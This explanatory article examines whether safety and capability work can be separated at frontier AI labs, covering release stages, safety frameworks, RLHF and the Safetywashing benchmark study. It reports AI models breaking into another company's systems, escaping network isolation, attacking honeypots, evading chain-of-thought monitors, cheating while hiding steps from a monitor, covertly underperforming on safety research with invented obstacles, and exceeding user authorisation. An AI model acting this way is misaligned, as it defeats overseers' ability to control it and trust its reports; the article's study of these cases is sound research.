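# Can safety research and capability development be separated inside a frontier AI company, and who decides when a model is released?

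## How a frontier model moves from research to release

A frontier AI company, also called a lab, trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies also employ many of the people who study how to make such models safe. Safety research is work meant to make a model less likely to cause serious harm, whether because someone misuses it or because it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Capability development is work meant to make a model able to do more, or do it better, faster or more cheaply.

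This arrangement raises the question of whether a company can separate safety research from capability development. It also raises the questions of who makes the release decision and how much of the safety value, meaning the serious harm that a company's safety effort prevents, depends on that decision. Release means giving the public or a selected group outside the company access to a model.

This section follows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, because the company published several accounts of its development along the way. Most of the detail therefore comes from OpenAI itself, and other labs may order the steps differently.

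### Research and training

A model begins as ideas, such as a new design for the network or a cheaper way to score answers. Capability researchers try these on small models and keep the ones that seem likely to work at full size. Safety researchers also run small experiments, for instance on how to detect deception. At this stage, a research manager can drop an idea for very little money. Both groups now hand much of the work to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This is why labs talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported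 that nobody had achieved a fully autonomous version by late November 2026.

Pretraining comes next. In this first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict data, most of it text. Capability staff choose the data, the size of the model and the computing budget. Safety staff can change the data, for example by removing hazardous material, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes some of Astra's improvement in behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data. The company could decline to start the training run, make it smaller or halt it partway.

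The pretrained model then goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. Capability staff build the tasks and graders, for instance in coding or mathematics. Safety staff add their own training, on honesty or refusing dangerous requests, and monitor the run. Much of this is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, to catch unwanted behaviour.

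OpenAI described its version in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

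Reinforcement learning is also a stage at which OpenAI has publicly halted work. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, including some of Astra's training. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Another halt followed in September, after a research model in training used a configuration flaw to get around its network isolation. That halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of an OpenAI post. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of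 a stop command.

### Testing, internal use and release

Testing overlaps with training. Capability staff want to know how well the model does useful work, while safety staff want to know what a malicious user could do with it and what it might do without being asked. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies that now test throughout development rather than relying only on a final check before launch.

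OpenAI tested Astra's abilities partly on 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. While working on them, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also tested behaviour with "honeypots", planted opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took these opportunities in 56% of tests, and Astra took them in none. OpenAI ran these tests in simulation without its cyber safeguards, so the figures do not measure behaviour in ordinary use.

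Outsiders may also help test a model before release. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, an older model, more than 100 external red-teamers (people who try to defeat a model's safeguards) had access for several months to snapshots from different stages of training. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, would see more.

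A test result can stop work on a model long before the company decides whether to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, whether or not outsiders ever get access. Capability staff use the new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. IT之家 reported that OpenAI employees can connect a model at this stage to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. Safety staff monitor what the model does there. For Astra, they also ran what OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation, so internal use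 had to wait for the result. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a model behave as its makers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. At this stage, the company can stop staff from using the model or block the model's access to particular systems.

In a limited release, the company gives chosen outsiders access to the model or some of its functions. Product and capability teams learn how it performs on real work, while safety staff vet applicants and look for abuse. The company can decline to widen the group. OpenAI at first gave Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November, it also offered a specialised model first to a few vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

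General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. Astra's general release began on 3 September, with the cyber restrictions still in place. Capability staff keep making the model faster and cheaper to run. Safety staff run the filters and monitors, which for Astra cover all outside use that involves tools. A company can still restrict or switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

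A company can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version in the same line, in November.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who approves going ahead. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. The requirement for safeguards during development is why the Astra finding slowed work inside the company.

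METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. xAI, for example, set them only for deployment. These counts are as of December 2025, and all twelve companies had left themselves room to revise their frameworks. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

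Someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because test scores alone do not settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since the model may later do more with better tools and prompts. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

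A system card is a company's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. Outsiders usually read it only after the company has decided to release the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through a recent system card from OpenAI. The card covers internal deployment and the threshold findings, and in it OpenAI stated that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

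*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, which takes more than reporting results. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea earlier, during training, with structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, so the proposal does not yet describe current practice.

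### Advising, approving and overruling

When a company says that its safety team is "involved" in a release, it could mean that the team advises on the decision, makes it, or can overrule it. An adviser examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company can reject. An approver is the person or body that decides whether the model is released. Someone who can overrule can reverse the approver's decision.

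OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company may divide these roles. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee "provides oversight". Oversight can include the power to reverse a decision, or it can mean little more than a right to hear about one. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but a company could write such a provision without giving anyone outside management the power to block a decision.

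It also matters whether a power to overrule can be used to block a launch or to proceed with one. A board that can block a launch the chief executive wants protects against haste, whereas a chief executive who can launch over a safety team's objections makes haste more likely.

The teams that answer OpenAI's monitoring alerts can pause a training run within the hour, but that authority doesn't give them a say over release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training as informing the choice to continue or modify a run, which makes the monitoring's role advisory.

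### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Safety research and capability development are both defined by the purpose of the work. Defining them by effect would be easier to check, but it would put much of the work in both categories.

Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and scores each attempt by running a set of tests. The model may learn to alter the tests, or to write code that passes them and does nothing else. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving the purpose of the task. OpenAI counts it among the misaligned behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve. A safety researcher might tighten the grader to remove the model's tendency to cheat, and a product engineer might make the same change because customers want software that works.

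To find out whether a model could help with an attack, safety staff have to bring out its full ability with careful prompts and good tools, which is called capability elicitation. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect a weak test. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared included a commitment to capability elicitation. The same methods may also improve the model's performance in ordinary work.

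Refusals are a third case. OpenAI reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. Fewer needless refusals make the product more useful, and it would be hard to say how much of the training budget went to safety and how much to usefulness.

A capability externality is a gain in general capability that safety research produces as a side effect. Safetywashing is presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. An outsider who sees only the finished model will struggle to tell the two apart, because the difference lies in what people intended and how they described the gain.

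The overlap between safety and capability work is far from total, though. Cutting a training environment off from the internet does not make the model more capable, and OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought great cost and delays to frontier research. Security measures like these are easier to classify as safety or capability work than a better grader is.

### Why separability affects the weight of the release decision

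If a lab can do safety research that adds little capability, each such project can lower risk whatever the company later decides about release, so the release decision is one safeguard among several. If most safety research also makes models more capable, a researcher who joins a lab helps to speed up the progress she is worried about. The net value of her work then depends much more on whether someone uses it to hold back a dangerous model or fix it before release.

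When OpenAI tested Astra, for example, it found that the model controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI published the findings and released the model after judging that its safeguards were sufficient. The research did not determine that decision, and whether the findings prevent harm depends partly on what the people with authority over later models do about them.

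Even if safety research and capability development turn out to be inseparable, the most important decision might come before release, when a company decides whether to start a training run or give a new model access to its own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested and had no customers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

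## The case that safety work and capability work cannot be pulled apart

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress".

People who hold this view usually rely on some mix of four claims: the same techniques make a model both safer and more capable, the most important safety problems appear only in the most capable models, safer behaviour is often more useful, and safety researchers now need capable models to do their work. Some of these claims have better evidence than others, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

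### The same techniques serve both ends

Pachocki's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which he called key to training the early AI assistants. After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. When researchers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story prompts.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to fix this. The project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and it had three steps:

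1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, between four and nine, and a contractor ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The imitation-trained model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The team subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its starting point, to limit reward hacking.

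The second step turns human taste into a number. For two answers A and B, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a contractor prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (another word for weights). Contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

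Safety improved too, though by less. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT fabricated information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When prompted to produce toxic language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The team had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, which makes this result less surprising.

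The technique used to train InstructGPT improved both safety and usefulness, and it improved usefulness more. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model, which gives a company a commercial reason to fund alignment work.

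Still, making a model more useful does not always make it more capable. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some pretraining data back into training. They also noted that developers may not adopt a technique that greatly reduces performance. This gives safety researchers a reason to favour methods that reduce capability only slightly or even improve it, so some of the overlap between safety and capability comes from what labs are willing to use.

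Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) addressed a long-running argument over whether RLHF was really safety research. Anthropic said it was, because the company's later safety methods would have been impossible without it. But Anthropic also divided its research into three kinds and put RLHF under "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It put work to find out whether a model is in fact aligned under "alignment science". This includes interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into steps that people can understand. The claim that safety and capability work share techniques fits training methods much better than it fits this kind of checking.

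Pachocki makes a different distinction, between goal alignment (whether the model tries to do the task it was given) and value alignment (whether it keeps to good principles in unfamiliar situations, even when it believes nobody is watching). Customers pay for goal alignment, and most of InstructGPT's gains seem to be of that kind. When Pachocki talks about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment, which overlaps less obviously with commercial work.

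### The most important problems appear only in the most capable models

Anthropic said in 2023 that a major reason it exists is that safety work cannot be separated from capability work. It thought that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also wanted to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, it expected that only work on large models could prove it. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because interpretability and retraining require control of the model.

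The same document allows for a good deal of safety research on models below the frontier. Anthropic intended to study deception and strategic planning by deliberately training those traits into small models too weak to do harm. Its interpretability researchers had already had some success with small language models.

Events since then have mostly favoured the claim. No model of 2023 could have joined hundreds of others in breaking into Hugging Face, so researchers could not have studied that behaviour then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

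This argument is awkward for a frontier lab in two ways. If the models of 2023 were too primitive for studying these particular problems, then frontier access that year gave researchers less insight into them than Anthropic suggested, although they may have learned a lot about methods. And if the models of 2026 are a rich source of insight, safety researchers already have plenty to study. Amodei accepts this second consequence. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The argument therefore supports giving safety researchers access to very capable models much more strongly than it supports building the next one quickly.

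### Safer behaviour is often more useful behaviour

OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. It was also better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to read. These safety gains are also selling points, because someone who lets an AI agent operate her computer doesn't want it to delete her files or spend her money without asking.

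ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." She described the trade-off as between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", by which she meant that a model should keep working on a task when it meets friction.

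Suppose an agent repairing a program lacks permission to open a server it needs. A lazy agent gives up, and the customer complains. A very persistent agent looks for another way into the server. The best agent probably stops and asks, but a customer who wanted the job done overnight might call that lazy too. According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but fell short on keeping to what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. She did not say that the improvement caused the shortcomings.

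The claim that safer models are more useful holds better when the harm would fall on the customer than when it would fall on someone else. InstructGPT, for example, usually followed instructions even when the result could hurt people. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the model's greatest limitation, but a user with bad intentions would have found it useful.

Jain's trade-off between persistence and restraint weakens the idea that safety involves no net loss of capability, but it doesn't support separating safety work from capability work. If increasing one reduces the other, a capability team can't set a model's persistence without also making a safety decision.

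### Safety research now relies on capable models

Pachocki doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. For this reason, OpenAI has made automated alignment research a priority. The best recent evidence that such help is practical comes from Anthropic.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

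For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a training method and write it up as a short paper before it had any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five safety tests. All five could see the scores and build on one another's code.

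Chen and colleagues scored each method on each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a single test without improvement made the overall score zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

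For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Twenty-eight human safety researchers, each given up to eight hours to devise a method, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

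Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a contest between humans and agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. It may be more telling that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

This work depended on capable models, since a weak model could not have read the literature, written the training code and learned from failed runs. Little in the set-up is specific to safety. If mathematics tests replaced the safety tests, similar agents could be doing capability research. The fixes, however, left general ability largely intact, which suggests that safety research can produce fairly specific results even with a general tool. But the check only detected losses of ability, so we can't tell from the study whether some fixes also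 made the models more capable.

The study also covers only the easier part of the problem, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they picked faults that already had public tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain errors that both humans and agents miss, leaving the lab confident in a model it had failed to align. Even on the easier tasks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, sometimes by hiding a rule-breaking step from the monitor.

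A capable model may also do worse on safety research than on other work. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report on matched coding tasks presented as either safety research or capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety label and about 16% under the capability label, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem when Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles in their own work. In most of those sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

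The cause may be fairly innocent. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the model was acting strategically and suggested that it treats such tasks as dubious but doesn't openly refuse them. Others whom thezvi quotes suspect that training against misuse had affected legitimate research too, because a researcher testing a model's defences makes requests that resemble an attacker's. If they are right, safety training made the model less useful for safety research. Whatever the cause, a lab that relied on such a model would get more help with capability work than with safety work.

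### When a capability choice costs safety

Safety work also depends on capability work, because a change that makes a model more capable can spoil a method that safety staff rely on. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Pachocki, called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "fragile opportunity". Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, recalls their recommendation that developers consider how their development decisions affect this ability.

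Human-readable reasoning is fragile because it came about by luck. A language model passes information through a stack of perhaps a hundred layers to produce each token. If a problem needs more processing than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. Labs adopted this written reasoning because it made models better at hard problems, and it happened to be in a language people can read.

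Astra introduced recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one before the model writes anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model. If the information passes through the middle two layers three times, the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model does eight layers of processing for one token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 and need less memory. But more of the thinking may take place where nobody can read it.

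OpenAI published figures on how much harder Astra is to monitor than earlier models. It tested whether models could alter their written reasoning when instructed to. Developers would prefer models to be bad at this. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The news site Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, including problems that would take a human expert about half an hour.

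The dispute in September 2026 was over whether recurrent depth was to blame for the decline. Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astral Codex Ten explains the reply by noting that monitoring depends on how much processing a model can do between one written token and the next. A loop that doubles the depth is therefore no worse for monitoring than twice as many layers, and labs have added layers for years without anyone objecting. OpenAI also attributed the decline mostly or entirely to other causes, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts this.

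The reply is reasonable as far as Astra goes, but the other causes Pachocki lists aren't reassuring. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. And their reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise in training, which blurs the boundary OpenAI had drawn around unsupervised reasoning. At least two of these are capability gains, so by OpenAI's own account, ordinary progress is weakening the monitoring whether or not the loop is involved.

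Critics worry more that a lab that benefits from a little looping may later try a lot. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper, had since joined OpenAI and were pressing the issue there with a colleague, Jasmine Wang. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, they wrote that labs relying on monitorability "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability".

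Pachocki had made a similar promise at Astra's launch, saying that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if monitoring fell below a certain level. Transformer pointed out that he did not specify the level. He told reporters that the company had been discussing possible standards with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Capability researchers normally decide how a network is designed, but a company that separated its safety staff from them would still need the safety staff to take part in that decision.

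### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

If the two kinds of work are inseparable, one conclusion is that people who care about safety have to work at the frontier. Anthropic reached this conclusion in 2023, when it wrote that safety research on frontier systems requires an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". Pachocki similarly says that OpenAI decided around 2017 to seek far more computing power than it had planned because it believed this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier of AI research" and to influence what followed.

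The best reply is about incentives. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's 2023 document, Matuschak objects that the document does not discuss what founders, funders and employees stand to gain. He writes that all of them "will face enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company claiming it will resist has to explain how. He also asks why other labs would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic publishes.

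Pachocki's essay gives this objection some support, because a lab has to do more and more to stay at the frontier. In 2017 it needed more computing power. Now, he writes, OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right thing for the research community to do collectively. Each step may make sense for a lab that wants influence, while the labs together reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

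The opposite conclusion is that safety work inside these companies speeds up the danger and may do more harm than good. Anthropic itself described "a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies" and said that it must make every effort to avoid it. Critics think this is roughly what has happened. RLHF turned text predictors into products, which brought in money for larger models. A respected safety team also helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and reassure regulators.

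The best answer to this is that if safety researchers stayed away, the lab would still train its models, with fewer people looking for faults. Customers wanted assistants that follow instructions, so capability teams had a strong reason to develop something like RLHF on their own, perhaps a little later. Outsiders can catch some faults. According to thezvi, someone who works at MIRI, a research institute outside the labs, reported in September that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into work related to the institute. But OpenAI's own researchers ran the matched tasks and searched the reasoning the model wrote during their colleagues' everyday use. Anthropic adds that developers may spend more on safety once they see that it makes their models more valuable.

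This answer is weakest for someone who improves the training of a model that the company is about to sell, because the gain in usefulness is immediate and the gain in safety may be slight. It is much stronger for someone who tests whether a model is hiding its reasoning, because that work brings in little revenue and a company under commercial pressure might not do it unless someone inside insisted.

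## The case that they can be told apart by measurement and choice of project

People who think safety research and capability development can be told apart usually accept that the two overlap. They argue that the amount of overlap varies by project, and that researchers can measure it and choose their projects accordingly.

### Improving safety faster than capability

This view rests on the principle of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce a danger and slowing down those that add to it. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an AI safety textbook, advises researchers to watch for side effects of their work on capabilities and to accelerate safety more than capabilities.

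Applied strictly, the principle requires a safety project to improve a measure of safety without changing general capability. A team can check this on a single model by running a safety test and some general tests before and after applying its new method. If the model resists more attacks afterward and its mathematics score hasn't changed, the project passes.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on RLHF, thinks the strict rule throws away too much. He would judge a project by something like

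safety progress − X × acceleration of capability,

where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration. A project with one unit of safety and no acceleration is worth 1. A project with ten units of safety and one of acceleration is worth 10 − X, so it is the better choice unless X is more than 9. Someone who thinks that a slightly earlier arrival of dangerous AI would be a disaster will set X very high and end up close to the strict rule again.

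### How the "Safetywashing" study measured overlap

Either version of the rule needs a way to tell a gain in safety from a gain in capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for one by asking whether models that do well on general tests also do well on safety tests. They used 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to hold conversations, and 27 base models, which had mostly gone through pretraining alone. All of these came out by mid-2024 and were far weaker than Astra, so the figures are now history. The method had four steps:

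1. They collected every model's results on 12 capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled the results on each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled result, each w is a weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1.
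4. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher results always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the ranking by safety matched the ranking by capability.

If the 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on everything would score about 3.5. The top chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models, so it is a good summary but leaves out a fair amount.

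Step 4 uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). When there are no ties among n models, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Here are five invented models and three invented safety tests, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Capability score | Avoiding misconceptions | Resisting jailbreaks | Lacking weapons knowledge |
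|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| B | −1 | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 1 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 3 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | **0.9** | **−0.1** | **−0.9** |

On the misconceptions test, only B and C are out of order, and each is one place off. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A lab could raise its score on this test just by training a more capable model. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and here a model's capability barely predicts how well it resists them. On the weapons test, the more capable models mostly do worse.

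Five models are too few for a real study. If the rankings were random, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger in either direction would turn up about one time in twelve.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues found these correlations for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
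| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in supervision research | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
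| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to rules when a user tries to break them | 0.16 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
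| WMDP (three tests) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by comparing the capability benchmarks with one another, and found an average correlation of about 0.68. A safety benchmark at 0.8 therefore correlates more strongly with the capability score than two capability benchmarks typically do with each other. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Many also correlated with the computing power used in training, including TruthfulQA at 0.83.

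Ren and colleagues use these results to argue that verbal reasoning about which research is "really" safety is unreliable. In work on resistance to deliberately misleading input, for example, people defend ANLI and the jailbreak tests with similar arguments, but ANLI scores correlate closely with capability, while jailbreak scores have a slight negative correlation with it. In ethics, tests of knowledge tracked capability but tests of behaviour didn't. They offer this as a possible pattern and warn against relying on it without measuring.

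A change in scoring can be enough to remove the overlap. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

where c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and the whole difference comes from accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based only on the first part had a correlation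 of 0.20.

Labs sometimes report tests that track capability as if they measured safety. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions whose text supplies the answer. Its designers included these only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, and scores on them have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting these scores as a safety metric for its Gemma models. They blame safetywashing on public relations, grant applications, and a habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

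### What later studies found

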